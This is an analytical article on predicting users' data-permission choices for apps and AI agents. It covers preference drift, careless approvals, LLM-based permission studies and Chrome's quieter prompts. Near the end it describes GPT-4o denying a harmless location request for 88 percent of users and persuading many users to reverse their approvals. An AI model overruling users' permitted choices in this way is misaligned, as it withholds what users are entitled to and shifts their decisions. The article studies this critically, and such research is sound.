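The majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, depends on the share of denials. Always denying would have matched 60 percent of the answers in the 2017 Berkeley study, while always allowing would have matched 76 percent in the 2018 study, where denials took effect. SmarPer's predictor also had to choose among three answers instead of two.

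The Berkeley medians also give little information about the users with the lowest accuracy. Wu and colleagues instead report an average over all decisions, so every mistake lowers their figure.

The studies also divided their data differently. Wu and colleagues split the answers by task instead of by time. This mattered less than it would on a phone used for weeks, because participants gave all their answers in one short session. But a single session can't show whether someone would answer the same way a month later.

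Olejnik and colleagues came closer to real use by adding each user's decisions to the training data in time order and testing on 20 decisions from the second half of the study. However, their 80 percent accuracy comes from the largest training set, which seems to include decisions made after some of the test decisions. The 2017 Berkeley study also tested in time order, but its repeated prompts made the answers easier to predict.

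All four accuracy figures measure agreement with the answers people gave when asked. In their 2015 study, Wijesekera and colleagues instead used what participants said about screenshots at the end of the week. Other researchers score decisions against a fixed standard. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people using a conventional prompt approved 110 of an agent's 120 legitimate requests, but also 66 of its 120 unsafe ones. A predictor that copied every answer would agree with users 100 percent of the time and with the researchers' standard 68 percent of the time.

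*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses the assigned task as its standard for which actions to allow. In one condition, a language model reviewed 18 actions by an agent. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task, so it made no false allows and asked three unnecessary questions. But the standard is the same for everyone, so the result doesn't show how well the review would match a particular user's preferences.

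An average can hide different kinds of mistake even when the standard is fixed. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents ask before acting when a policy requires it. The agents made the right choice in 99.7 percent of cases where they had to ask, but in only 73.5 percent of cases where they were free to act. The average of the two, about 87 percent, doesn't show that nearly all the mistakes occurred when agents were free to act. The 73.5 percent figure is also unreliable, because most of those mistakes came from four flawed test templates.

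Researchers can compare methods fairly by testing them on the same decisions. Olejnik and colleagues tested several models this way. A support vector machine trained separately for each user was right 84 percent of the time, four points more than their preferred method. By contrast, the accuracy of ask-on-first-use ranged from 51.3 to about 85 percent across the three Berkeley studies, although the rule had not changed.

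## What happens when a user's preferences change?

A predictor that has learned a user's answers perfectly can still become less accurate if her preferences later change. Preference drift is a change over time in what a user would allow in the same context. It is hard to detect because other causes can produce the same record of answers, and because a system that asks fewer questions gets fewer answers that could reveal it.

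### Three explanations for the same two answers

Suppose the traveler's permission history has two entries for her booking tool and her calendar. She allowed the request in March and denied it in June. There are at least three possible explanations:

| What happened | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| The context changed | In June the tool also wanted to pass her calendar to hotels, which the system did not record | Keep both answers and start recording the new circumstance |
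| Her preference changed | The request was the same, but she stopped trusting the company after a data breach | Follow the new answer and stop using the old one |
| She answered at random | She tapped a button to get rid of the prompt | Keep the old prediction and ask again before changing it |

If the system chooses the wrong explanation, it will mishandle later requests. If only the context changed and the system discards the March approval, it will block or ask about requests she still approves. If she has stopped trusting the company but the system treats her denial as an accident, it will keep sharing her calendar with them.

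Asking again in the same context helps tell a change of mind from an accident. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that her preference has changed since March, and that she gives the wrong answer by accident 5 percent of the time. The odds of a change start at 1 to 19, and each denial multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The probability that she has changed her mind is 50 percent after one denial, 95 percent after two and 99.7 percent after three. This assumes that her accidents are independent and that the context is the same. If she keeps refusing because of something the system doesn't record, her denials will look just like a change of mind.

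### How often people contradict themselves

In their 2017 paper, Wijesekera and colleagues state that users give conflicting answers about the same app and permission nearly 50 percent of the time. The figure comes from their 2015 study, in which participants gave all their answers in a single survey. Their preferences had almost no time to change, so the figure doesn't mean that people change their minds half the time.

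Context probably caused most of the conflict, since about two thirds of it disappeared when Wijesekera and colleagues compared only answers for which the app's visibility also matched. The comparison is rough because it involves different pairs of answers. The rest could be due to circumstances the phones didn't record or to random answers.

The 2017 study is a better source on changing preferences because its participants answered over several weeks. The ask-on-first-use policy was wrong about 15 percent of the time for the median participant, but some of these errors came from changes of context and accidents, so changing preferences can explain only some of them.

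### Imagined changes and an agent's mistakes

In *“What if?” Predicting Individual Users’ Smart Home Privacy Preferences and Their Changes*, Barbosa, Park and colleagues (2019) tried to predict what would make people more or less comfortable with smart-home devices. They surveyed 698 people in the United States. Each participant rated their comfort with four imaginary data flows from 1 to 5 and said whether they would allow each one. In one example, a manufacturer used the ages of everyone at home to increase its revenue.

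Participants who were uncomfortable then chose up to three of 13 circumstances that would make them more comfortable, and the others chose up to three that would make them less comfortable. Consent was the most common choice in both groups. Giving consent would have made people more comfortable in 48.5 percent of cases, and controlling when data was shared would have in 38 percent. Comfortable participants also often objected to sensitive data and to uses beyond the device's main purpose.

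Barbosa and colleagues used the same measure as the Portuguese phone study, on which guessing scores 0.5. Their model of allow and deny answers scored 0.868, and their model of whether a circumstance would make someone more or less comfortable scored 0.899. The second score is less impressive than it looks because the survey fixed the direction of the change, so anyone who was uncomfortable could only become more comfortable. The model therefore mainly had to predict how comfortable the person was at the start, and one of its inputs was that person's average comfort with the manufacturer, apparently across the same four scenarios.

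No participant in this study changed their mind over time. Its findings are more useful for identifying when a system should ask the user again, such as when a manufacturer starts using data for a new purpose or storing it permanently.

An agent's mistakes may also make people less willing to share data. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 82.8 percent of participants chose "always share" at least once when the imaginary assistant requested only necessary data, compared with 74.4 percent in the five questions where it mistakenly requested unnecessary data too. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68 to 78.8 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that users keep reassessing their trust in an agent and grant less when it makes a mistake.

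The evidence for this is weak. Participants had only five chances to choose "always share" in the questions with mistakes and 15 in the others, which could explain the first difference. That can't explain the second, but participants may have refused to share the unnecessary data without trusting the agent any less. To show a loss of trust, researchers would have to compare answers to the same request before and after a mistake.

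### Approval habits over several months

Some evidence on longer periods comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of people who use Claude Code, its programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving any individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, this rose to more than 40 percent among users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

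*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) attributes the gradual shift to growing trust. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have changed the setting to match what they already wanted. People who dislike prompts may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions. The approval data covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, less than five months before publication.

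These figures are about how often people want to be asked, so they don't show whether someone who refused to let an agent delete files in October would allow it in January. But they suggest that experienced users express more of their objections by interrupting. A predictor that learns only from answers to prompts would miss those objections.

### A classifier that updates after every answer

Wijesekera and colleagues built a version of their phone classifier that could adapt to changing preferences. It learns online, adjusting its weights after each new answer instead of retraining on the whole history. In their design, the phone sends the features of recent prompts to a server, which returns updated weights. This takes at most 6 kilobytes of data a day. The phone could also train the classifier itself at night while it charges.

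The classifier learns by stochastic gradient descent. In a common form of this method, each answer changes the weights w by

w ← w + η(y − p)x

where x is the list of features, p is the predicted probability of "allow", and y is 1 if the user allowed the request and 0 if she denied it. The learning rate η controls the size of the step. An answer that the classifier expected hardly changes the weights, while a surprising one changes them more.

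Suppose a prediction depends on a single feature with the value 1, and the classifier predicts approval with a probability of 0.9. With a learning rate of η = 1, three denials in a row bring the probability below 0.5, but a single accidental denial already lowers it to 0.79. With η = 0.1, an accidental denial has little effect, but it takes about 30 denials to bring the probability below 0.5. A higher learning rate therefore makes the system adapt faster to a real change in preferences, but also react more strongly to a random answer.

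To test the classifier, Wijesekera and colleagues trained it on part of the 4,224 answers, then gave it the rest one at a time in the order people had answered. They recalculated features such as the user's denial rates at each step, so the classifier used only information that would have been available on the phone at the time. It was 93.8 percent accurate on the last fifth of the answers.

This shows that the method works when answers arrive in order, but not that updating the classifier helped. Wijesekera and colleagues don't report how the same classifier would have done on those answers without updates. If it had done equally well, that would mean users' preferences had changed little.

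### Why six weeks and 18 minutes are too short

The phone data could not have shown much change in users' preferences. Wijesekera and colleagues collected it between February 5 and March 17, 2016. On average, the phones prompted a participant only 2.28 times about the same combination of app, permission and visibility. With so few repeats, researchers can't tell whether a contradictory answer is the start of a new preference or an accident.

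Slow drift could still matter. If 2 percent of a user's preferences changed each month, only about 3 percent would change in six weeks, which would be hard to notice among the other contradictions. After a year, about 22 percent (1 − 0.98¹²) of what the system had learned would be out of date.

The 18-minute survey by Wu and colleagues also can't show whether preferences stay stable over months, and they expect preferences to change, for example when a user stops trusting a company. To measure such changes, researchers would need to put the same requests to the same people several months apart. They would also need to repeat some requests after a few days to find out how often people contradict themselves when little has changed.

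### Answers that the system no longer collects

Once a system allows a type of request automatically, the user no longer answers questions about it. If she changes her mind, the permission history stays the same, and so does the predictor's confidence. This missing-answer problem gets worse if the system also counts its own approvals as the user's, because the outdated preference then seems better supported with each one.

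Suppose a user's agent makes 50 requests of the same type each day, and the system asks her about a random 2 percent of them, or one a day. One morning she decides she no longer wants to allow these requests. If the system needs three denials before it changes its prediction, it takes about three days to collect them. In that time the agent makes 150 requests, and the system allows 147 of them against her wishes.

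If the system needs k denials and asks the user about a fraction q of requests, it allows about k(1 − q)/q requests before it gets those denials. The table shows the result for three denials and 50 requests a day.

| Share of requests put to the user | Questions | Time to collect three denials | Requests allowed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 a day | less than a day | 27 |
| 2% | 1 a day | 3 days | 147 |
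| 0.5% | 1 every 4 days | 12 days | 597 |
| 0% | none | never | all |

The wait is longer if the agent makes several types of requests. If the 50 requests are spread evenly over ten types and the user changes her mind about one, a question about that type comes up only once every ten days. The system would still allow about 147 requests against her wishes, but this would take about a month instead of three days.

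These figures also assume that the system chooses its questions at random. If it asks only when its confidence is low, as most of the predictors do, it will never ask about a type for which its confidence is already high. The user might notice a wrong denial because something stops working, but a wrong approval usually has no visible effect. A change from "allow" to "deny" is therefore harder to detect than the reverse, and missing it exposes data.

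The newest agents may collect even fewer answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a mode, now the default on several plans, that lets the agent work for longer without manual review.

### What each remedy costs

A system can give recent answers more weight, for instance by halving an answer's weight every 30 days. Suppose the traveler approved 20 calendar requests two months ago and denied three this week. If all answers count equally, her denial rate is 3/23, or 13 percent. If weights halve every 30 days, the 20 approvals count as only five, so the rate is 3/8, or 38 percent. If weights halve every 15 days, the rate is 71 percent.

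Giving old answers less weight also makes the system lose information about preferences that haven't changed. This can lead to more false allows, which the predictor by Wu and colleagues made when it had a shorter history. Old answers may be the only ones available for rare requests, such as sending income records to a tax service once a year. Weighting also can't make up for missing answers. If the history consists of 20 old approvals, the denial rate is zero no matter how little each one counts. The system's confidence should therefore fall as its evidence ages, until it asks the user again.

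Putting an expiry date on each standing permission ensures that the system will ask the user again. If a permission lapses after 30 days, it can outlast the user's preference by at most 30 days, and by about 15 on average. However, a user with 60 such permissions would have to renew two a day, mostly to confirm earlier answers. A permission might also lapse while an agent is working overnight, leaving the task unfinished until morning. The system could ask less often by setting short limits for passport scans and long ones for film preferences.

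With occasional re-asking, the system asks the user about a few randomly chosen requests even when it is confident of the answer. This also gives an unbiased estimate of how often its predictions are wrong, but a precise estimate takes a long time. At one question a day, two wrong predictions in 30 days would suggest an error rate of 7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 22 percent. Some questions will annoy the user because the answer seems obvious. The system can ask more often about data that would be harmful to share by mistake.

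The system can also use the answers to its random questions to detect a change in preferences. For example, it might go back to asking every time if two of the last three answers contradict its predictions. In the example with 50 requests a day, it would detect a real change after about two days and allow 98 unwanted requests in the meantime. If the user accidentally gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, this rule would cause about two false alarms a year. Requiring three contradictions in a row would make false alarms much rarer but increase the number of unwanted approvals to 147.

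A detector can respond faster if it also uses signs that don't require a prompt, such as an interruption, an undone action or a new purpose for the data. These signs are ambiguous, though, because people also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to permission, as they did in Guo and colleagues' web-agent study.

Revocation is much clearer, because the user withdraws a permission herself. But the revocation may not last if the system cancels only the standing permission. If the traveler revokes the booking tool's access to her calendar and her 20 old approvals stay in the history, the predictor may allow the next request. The system has to remove those approvals too, or at least mark them as out of date.

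How hard it is to remove a user's old answers depends on the predictor. In the system by Wu and colleagues, the language model reads past answers from its prompt, so deleting them there is easy. But the collaborative filter was also trained on them, so the developer would have to retrain it without them and replace the suggestions it had added to the prompt. An online learner has a similar problem, because each update depends on the weights left by earlier ones. The reliable way to remove an answer is to restore a copy of the weights from before that answer and replay the later ones.

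Removing too many examples also discards useful information. The traveler's approvals for the booking tool may have helped the system predict that she would share her calendar with other tools, which she still trusts. The system can't tell from a revocation alone whether it should apply to those tools too. Wijesekera and colleagues proposed a control panel to help users find the rule behind a decision and change it as their preferences evolve. The traveler could use such a panel to specify whether she means only the booking tool or every tool that requests her calendar. Until she does, the system can block the booking tool with a fixed rule that the predictor can't override, and require her approval before sharing the calendar with any other tool.

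## What does the system learn from careless approvals?

A user's recorded answers may not match her preferences, even if those preferences never change. People sometimes approve a request without thinking about it because they are in a hurry or have stopped reading the prompts. A predictor learns from these careless approvals as well as from considered ones. Researchers score it against the same kind of answers, so copying the careless approvals raises its measured accuracy.

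Suppose a user's agent makes 100 requests of one kind. On reflection she would want 30 of them denied, but she carelessly approves 18 of those 30. Her permission history then has 88 approvals and 12 denials. If nothing in the request context distinguishes the requests she wants denied, a system that follows her most frequent answer allows all 100.

| Who decides | Agreement with her clicks | Agreement with her wishes | Unwanted requests stopped |
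|---|---|---|---|
| The user, prompted every time | 100% | 82% | 12 of 30 |
| System that follows her most frequent answer | 88% | 70% | 0 of 30 |
| System that knows her wishes | 82% | 100% | 30 of 30 |

Researchers who choose the system that more accurately predicts the user's clicks would choose the one that stops nothing. That system is also worse for the user than ordinary prompts, which stopped 40 percent of the unwanted requests. The 60 percent rate of reflexive approvals is invented but plausible. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people using a conventional prompt approved 55 percent of an agent's unsafe requests.

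Careless answers also affect when a system should ask. With the penalties used earlier (10 for a false allow, 2 for a false deny and 1 for an interruption), it should ask about these requests if she answers correctly, since she wants only 70 percent of them allowed. But if she has stopped reading the prompts and approves 18 unwanted requests in every 100, asking has an average penalty of 1 + 0.18 × 10 = 2.8, while denying every request has an average penalty of 1.4.

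### How reliable approvals are

Wu and colleagues compared the data participants shared with the data each tool needed for its task, and with the data participants had picked as what they thought the assistant would need. When participants wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. When they correctly considered it unnecessary, they still shared it about 38 percent of the time, and in 17 percent of cases they chose "always share".

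The 78 percent mostly reflects mistaken beliefs. Someone who thinks a tool needs her data may approve the request after careful thought, and more thought wouldn't help unless she learned what the tool needs. The 38 percent is closer to carelessness, because these people approved something they had judged unnecessary, though some may not have minded sharing it.

Ninety-seven percent of participants shared unneeded data at least once, and 90 percent did so for at least 15 percent of the requests they saw. Wu and colleagues had even begun the survey with privacy questions to make people more cautious. The researchers say that most of their later analyses cover only necessary data, so the predictor's 85.1 percent accuracy probably doesn't reflect this over-sharing. In daily use, a predictor's permission history would include it.

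On phones, even an approval the user thought about can mislead a predictor. The answer to a first request also governs later requests that reveal sensitive data, but 79 percent of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. Wijesekera and colleagues add that about a third of the apps that request these permissions never read sensitive data.

Collecting more answers can make them less reliable. Wijesekera and colleagues warn that people who see frequent prompts, or prompts about requests that seem low-risk, may learn to pay less attention to serious ones later. They acknowledge that the repeated prompts in their own study carry the same risk.

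### Preferences in the user's own words

A system can ask users to describe their preferences instead of inferring them from clicks. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users in the United States and the United Kingdom to write a "privacy statement" for an imaginary permission assistant. Four guiding questions covered how comfortable they were with sharing personal information, how they traded privacy against convenience, which information they found sensitive and whom they trusted. The median participant spent about eight minutes on the statement. One participant wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs."

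Participants then decided on requests from 14 popular apps to access the calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. For 36 requests they saw only the app and the permission, and for 16 they also read about a situation, such as pressing the call button to phone a driver. After leaving out answers such as "not sure", the researchers had 14,682 decisions.

A language model received each statement and decided the same requests without seeing the user's answers. The table compares the user's decisions with those the model made with and without the statement.

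| Model | Agreement | False allows | False denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no statement | 66.5% | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o, with statement | 70.4% | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3, no statement | 67.4% | 10.1% | 22.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3, with statement | 69.9% | 6.4% | 23.7% |

Participants denied 56 percent of the requests, so denying everything would have matched that share of their answers. The statements raised agreement with participants' answers by at most four points, mainly because the models allowed fewer requests that participants had denied. Without the statements, six models agreed more often with the majority's choice for each request, matching it in 75 to 86 percent of cases, but this doesn't help a user who disagrees with the majority.

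The averages don't show how widely results varied between users. With the statement, GPT-4o's decisions matched one participant's 22 percent of the time and another's every time. Adding the statement raised agreement by 55 percentage points for one person and lowered it by 33 for another. Groschupp and colleagues examined the 20 participants with the largest changes and found that the statements raised agreement for people who had strong views and acted on them. Some of those for whom agreement fell had written permissive statements and then denied many requests, or written restrictive ones and then allowed many.

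When a user's statement contradicts her clicks, we can't tell from the contradiction alone which is right. The statement may describe how she would like to behave, and her clicks may be careless. Or she may have written the statement carelessly and then thought about each request. Agreement was slightly higher when statements were longer, and whether people filled in a form or talked to a chatbot made no significant difference overall.

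Written preferences can also lead to over-sharing. In six of the situations, the request had no apparent benefit for the user or was unrelated to what she was doing or to the app's purpose. One was a request for camera access when she liked a post on Instagram. The researchers expected participants to deny all six, but they approved 45 percent of these requests. Mistral allowed requests that the user had denied in 4.4 percent of these cases without written preferences and in 8.8 percent with them.

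Groschupp and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to eight of each user's decisions as examples, along with the statement. Agreement fell by about one point. The model became more cautious, as false allows fell by 5 to 7 points and false denies rose by 7 to 8 points. Past answers helped Wu and colleagues' predictor much more, but it had no written preferences to use.

### When users sided with the model

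While participants were still making decisions, GPT-4o decided the same requests and gave a reason for each decision. The researchers then showed each participant up to eight of GPT-4o's decisions, with the reasons, and asked whether they agreed. In 611 cases, either the participant or GPT-4o had allowed the request and the other had denied it.

| User's first answer | Model's decision | Cases | User sided with the model | User kept her own view |
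|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow | deny | 326 | 60% | 31% |
| allow once | deny | 65 | 65% | 25% |
| deny | allow | 220 | 27% | 64% |

In the remaining cases, people were unsure. Overall, they sided with the model in 49 percent of disagreements. They reversed about 61 percent of their disputed approvals, but only 27 percent of their disputed denials. If they did so because they had second thoughts, a denial is better evidence of what someone wants than an approval.

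But the model's reasons may have changed people's minds rather than revealed what they already wanted. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive. Each participant read an argument for the model's decision but none for her own, and one question covered both the decision and the argument. Agreeing was also the easy way to get through a half-hour survey.

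Simple deference can't explain the whole result, because people who were only deferring would have given up their denials as readily as their approvals. But arguments for caution may be more persuasive than arguments for approval, especially to people who have just written about their attitude to sharing. The disputed approvals and denials also concerned different requests. To separate reflection from persuasion, researchers could ask some participants to reconsider without an explanation and show others an argument for their original answer.

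One comparison in the study involves no explanation. Participants with Android phones could report which permissions they had actually granted to some of their apps. They had also made decisions about 472 of these permissions in the study, and had chosen "deny" for 23 percent of them. Some of the permissions on their phones may therefore be approvals they wouldn't give again. However, the study named only the app and the permission, whereas the original prompt may have appeared when they needed the feature. The mismatch was largest for the camera, at 36 percent, and people often grant camera access to take a picture.

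### The 79 to 99 percent estimate

Groschupp and colleagues combined these results into an estimate of how often the model was right. They counted every decision on which the user and the model agreed as correct, and then added the disagreements that other evidence resolved in the model's favor:

success = agreement + disagreement × share of disagreements resolved for the model

For requests without a described situation, this gives 71.0 + 29.0 × 0.549 = 86.9 percent, because users sided with the model in 54.9 percent of the disagreements they reviewed. The lowest estimate, 79 percent, also relies on users' feedback and covers the six situations where the researchers expected a denial. The highest, 99 percent, covers requests that the user's task required, such as camera access for a video call. For that figure, disagreements were settled using the researchers' expected answer.

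The formula can raise the model's score above its agreement with users but can never lower it, so it counts a careless approval as a success whenever the model makes the same mistake. In the six situations that called for a denial, GPT-4o denied 86.5 percent of requests, which is its accuracy by the researchers' own standard. The formula gives 93.5 percent because it also counts the 7 percent of requests that both the user and the model wrongly approved.

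A rule that denied every request would also do well. It would agree with 56 percent of all answers, and if users sided with it in 61 percent of the disagreements, as they did when the model denied requests they had approved, its estimated success would be about 83 percent. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts what users want. The users' feedback alone is more informative because it separates disputed approvals from disputed denials.

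### How one careless approval spreads

A careless approval does more damage when a system derives other decisions from it. ARIEL, the system by Flemings and colleagues, allows a new request if the user has approved one that asks for more in otherwise identical circumstances. Suppose it ranks data types in six levels, with ten types in each. If the traveler carelessly gives a booking tool access to a level 6 type, ARIEL can share all 60 types with that tool for the same purpose. A careless approval at level 1 would cover only ten types, so carelessness does the most harm on the requests that need the most thought.

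Careless approvals can also outweigh a considered refusal. Say the traveler refused the tool's request at level 3, and later approved requests at levels 5 and 6 by reflex. For a new request at level 4, her refusal counts toward denying it and the two approvals count toward allowing it, so ARIEL follows the majority and shares the data. A careless approval can also distort the rankings, for instance by ranking a stranger as more trusted than a friend, which would affect later requests from both.

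A system can also multiply the effect of a careless approval by storing its own decisions as the user's. Ten answers from the user in the opening example would typically include nine approvals, about two of them careless, and one denial. The estimated probability of approval is then 0.9, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 stops asking. If it allows the next 90 requests and records them as her approvals, the estimate rises to 0.99 even though she has made no new decisions. One new denial would have brought the original estimate below the threshold, but now it would take 11.

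To prevent this, the system should record who made each decision and learn only from the user's own. It also shouldn't treat silence as agreement, since most participants in the 2018 phone study never looked at the list of the classifier's decisions.

Nobody has published a measurement of this feedback loop in a permission system, but the predictor by Wu and colleagues has a related weakness in that it tends to follow wrong suggestions drawn from other users' answers. Of these suggestions, 10.5 percent were wrong for the fifth of users it predicted worst, compared with 0.5 percent for the fifth it predicted best. Such suggestions can let one person's careless approvals affect what the system shares about somebody else.

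### Remedies

A system could learn faster from denials than from approvals. Feedback in the study by Groschupp and colleagues supports this, and so does the fact that nobody can take back disclosed data. In the opening example, each denial would have to count about three times as much as an approval for the system to estimate correctly that the user wants 30 percent of requests denied. But the right weight depends on how often she approves by reflex, which her clicks don't reveal. A careful user who wants exactly 12 percent denied would leave the same record, and the system would wrongly conclude that this user also wants 30 percent denied.

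This works better if the system records more context. If all 30 unwanted requests were for advertising, the system would record 18 approvals and 12 denials for that purpose. It would still allow advertising requests if it counted approvals and denials equally, but would deny them if each denial counted for more than one and a half approvals. It would continue to allow the other 70 requests, which she never denied. But if a user had given the same answers after considering each one, this weighting would block 18 advertising requests that she wanted to allow.

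Groschupp and colleagues tried a similar asymmetry in the confidence threshold. When GPT-4o had to be 100 percent certain to allow a request but only 50 percent certain to deny it, it decided 64 percent of requests and made no false allows. But the model denied about 65 percent of all requests before these thresholds were applied, so with them it must have denied almost everything it decided, and 30 percent of its decisions blocked something the user had allowed. The user would still have to make nearly all the approvals herself, with the same risk of answering by reflex.

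Ignoring very quick answers addresses the problem more directly. Suppose the user in the example approves 60 of the 100 requests by reflex, whether or not she would want them allowed, and considers the other 40, approving 28 and denying 12. If the system discards all the reflex approvals and nothing else, it finds the correct denial rate of 30 percent. If it discards only half of them, the rate is 17 percent. If it discards them all but also discards half of the considered approvals, because she recognized those requests at once and answered quickly, the rate is 46 percent.

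Response time is therefore a rough guide, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Groschupp and colleagues tested it. An experienced user may answer in a second because she had already made up her mind, and a slow answer may only mean she was distracted. People also deny by reflex, so a system that discards quick approvals but keeps quick denials would become too strict.

In a periodic review, the system shows the user her earlier approvals and asks whether she still agrees with them. It can keep the list short by including only approvals that a second judge disputes. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, GPT-4o would have denied about nine of the requests that the average participant had approved. If people took back 61 percent of those, as they did in the cases they reviewed, the review would remove five or six approvals. The list should show who received the data and why, but include no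 argument for either answer, since an argument may give the user doubts she didn't already have. If she confirms the whole list by reflex, her careless approvals will look like considered ones. Expiry dates and repeated questions have the same weakness.

Fixed limits on sensitive data don't depend on the user's attention. For example, the system could apply each approval of a passport scan only once and never use it to predict anything else. However, people already seem careful with such data. Participants in the survey by Wu and colleagues withheld Social Security numbers in 46 percent of cases where the task required them, and passport information in 54 percent. They were much less careful with data that seemed harmless, such as the name of a Slack workspace, which they overshared 89 percent of the time. Fixed limits therefore reduce the worst damage but miss most careless approvals.

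The system could instead compare each approval with a general norm and learn only from those that don't conflict with it. A language model without the user's preferences can make this comparison, but the results depend on the model. Of the six requests that should have been denied, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied only three. Some models accepted a justification because it sounded plausible, such as the claim that a booking app needs the user's location because the app provides a location-based service. Groschupp and colleagues also assumed that apps' requests aren't written to deceive the model.

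Other people's choices are not a safe source of norms either. Most participants allowed two of the six requests. A norm based on what most people approve would include their shared careless habits, so the norm has to come from something else, such as what the task requires.

### The charge of paternalism

All these remedies treat some of a user's recorded choices as less valid than others, which is arguably paternalistic. She is an adult who clicked "allow" for her own data, and not thinking hard about minor requests can be a sensible use of her time. Groschupp and colleagues themselves warn that automating permission decisions may reduce people's agency.

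The researchers' standards for careless approvals are also open to dispute. They expected people to deny six requests, including one from Airbnb for the user's location while she searched for a place to stay three months ahead. About 71 percent of participants allowed it. Some may not have noticed that the app didn't need their current location, but others may not have minded sharing it. When given the privacy statements, GPT-4o denied this request for 88 percent of users. If it had controlled their phones, it would have overruled most of them on a harmless request.

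The usual answer is that the system can respect a click without generalizing from it. When the traveler allows a request, the tool gets the data. The system can only infer whether she would also allow tomorrow's request, and she hasn't yet made a choice about that one, so there is nothing to overrule. The system leaves that decision to her if it asks again because the earlier approval looks careless, but it decides for her if it shares her data based on a click she barely noticed, even if this is described as following her preferences.

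This answer applies to discounting an approval as evidence, but not to blocking a request that the user has explicitly approved. It is also weaker when she has chosen "always allow", because she has then decided about later requests too. If she knew what that covered, the system should follow her choice even if most people would choose differently. The participant who wrote about granting every permission had thought about the question and acted accordingly, so second-guessing that person would be paternalistic. A fixed limit could still be justified where the data also concerns other people, such as the contacts in an address book, because the user's consent doesn't settle the matter for them.

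Users who never give a considered answer are the hard cases. The system can't infer a preference that a user hasn't formed, and asking her to reflect takes up the time she wanted to save. Any default involves a tradeoff, because following her clicks exposes more data, while discounting them interrupts her more often or blocks more of what she wants to do. She can notice and correct needless interruptions and blocks more easily than unwanted data exposure.

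## Should the prediction decide, recommend or only soften the prompt?

A wrong prediction does little harm if the user can correct it before anything happens, and more if the system has already acted on it. The table shows five roles a prediction can have when the traveler's booking tool requests access to her calendar, ordered by how much control each takes from her.

| Role | What she sees | If she does nothing |
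|---|---|---|
| Quieter prompt | a small icon instead of a dialog | the tool gets no access |
| Recommendation | a prompt with a suggested answer | the request waits |
| Proposed standing rule | "Always let this tool see when you are free?" | the system keeps asking |
| Decide and report | a notice that the tool read her calendar | the tool has access |
| Decide silently | nothing | the tool has access |

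The order is less strict in practice, because a prompt the user never notices has the same effect as a denial, and if she accepts a recommendation by reflex, the result is the same as an automatic decision.

### Quieter prompts in Chrome

Websites need the user's permission to send her notifications or read her location. In *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (2021), Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues at Google found that Chrome users granted only 10 percent of notification requests on desktop computers and 21 percent on Android. They designed a quieter prompt, which appears on a computer as a crossed-out bell in the address bar. The site can't send notifications unless the user clicks the bell and allows them.

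A quieter prompt cannot cause a false allow, because only the user can grant the permission. If the prediction is wrong, she misses some notifications until she finds the icon. Softening the prompt is therefore a suitable use for a predictor that is often wrong.

But the quiet prompt does influence the user's answer. Google tested quiet designs on small random groups of beta testers, regardless of their past answers. The design it later chose for computers reduced grants by 79 percent, and the one for Android reduced them by 89 percent. Google therefore had to limit the quiet prompt to requests that users would probably refuse anyway. At first it used fixed rules, showing the quiet prompt on the websites with the highest denial rates, to users who had denied three notification requests in a row within 28 days, and to anyone who had switched it on.

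Bilogrevic and colleagues tested these rules for ten days in March 2020 on more than 40 million users, half of whom got only ordinary prompts. The table shows the average percentages per user.

| Response | Android, ordinary | Android, with quiet prompts | Computer, ordinary | Computer, with quiet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 56.1 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| Ignored | 4 | 20 | 39.6 | 44.4 |
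| Granted | 20.1 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

Many people who would have had to deny a request could now ignore it, and grants hardly changed. These rates are more reliable than the paper's summary, which reports drops in denials of 22.5 and 30 percent but is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which platform. The summary also puts the loss of grants at 5 percent or less, but the grant rate on Android, averaged by website instead of by user, fell from 29.8 to 27.1 percent, a relative loss of about 9 percent.

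Google later replaced the three-denials rule with a learned model, which Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) describe in *Don't Interrupt Me*. The model is a neural network that runs on the user's device. Its inputs are how often the user granted, denied, dismissed or ignored ordinary prompts in the past 28 days, how many she saw, the types of permission and device, and whether she clicked or typed just before the request. Everyone has the same network, but its inputs include the user's own past answers, as in the Berkeley phone classifier. Google tuned it so that users would have granted at most 5 percent of the requests it quieted.

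In a sample of more than 20 million prompts on computers in June 2023, Chrome consulted the model for 43 percent of notification requests and quieted 96 percent of those, or about 41 percent of all notification requests. It consulted the model for 24 percent of location requests and quieted 81 percent of those, or about 19 percent of all location requests. The list of often-refused websites had covered only 1 to 3 percent of notification requests.

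Users granted 1 percent of the requests that the model quieted, which Harbach and colleagues report as 99 percent precision. However, the grant rate is low partly because the quiet prompt is easy to miss. If it prevents 79 percent of grants, as the desktop design did in the beta test, then users would have granted about 0.01/0.21, or 5 percent, of these requests in an ordinary prompt. The estimate is rough because Google has since changed the design, but it agrees with the 5 percent limit used in training.

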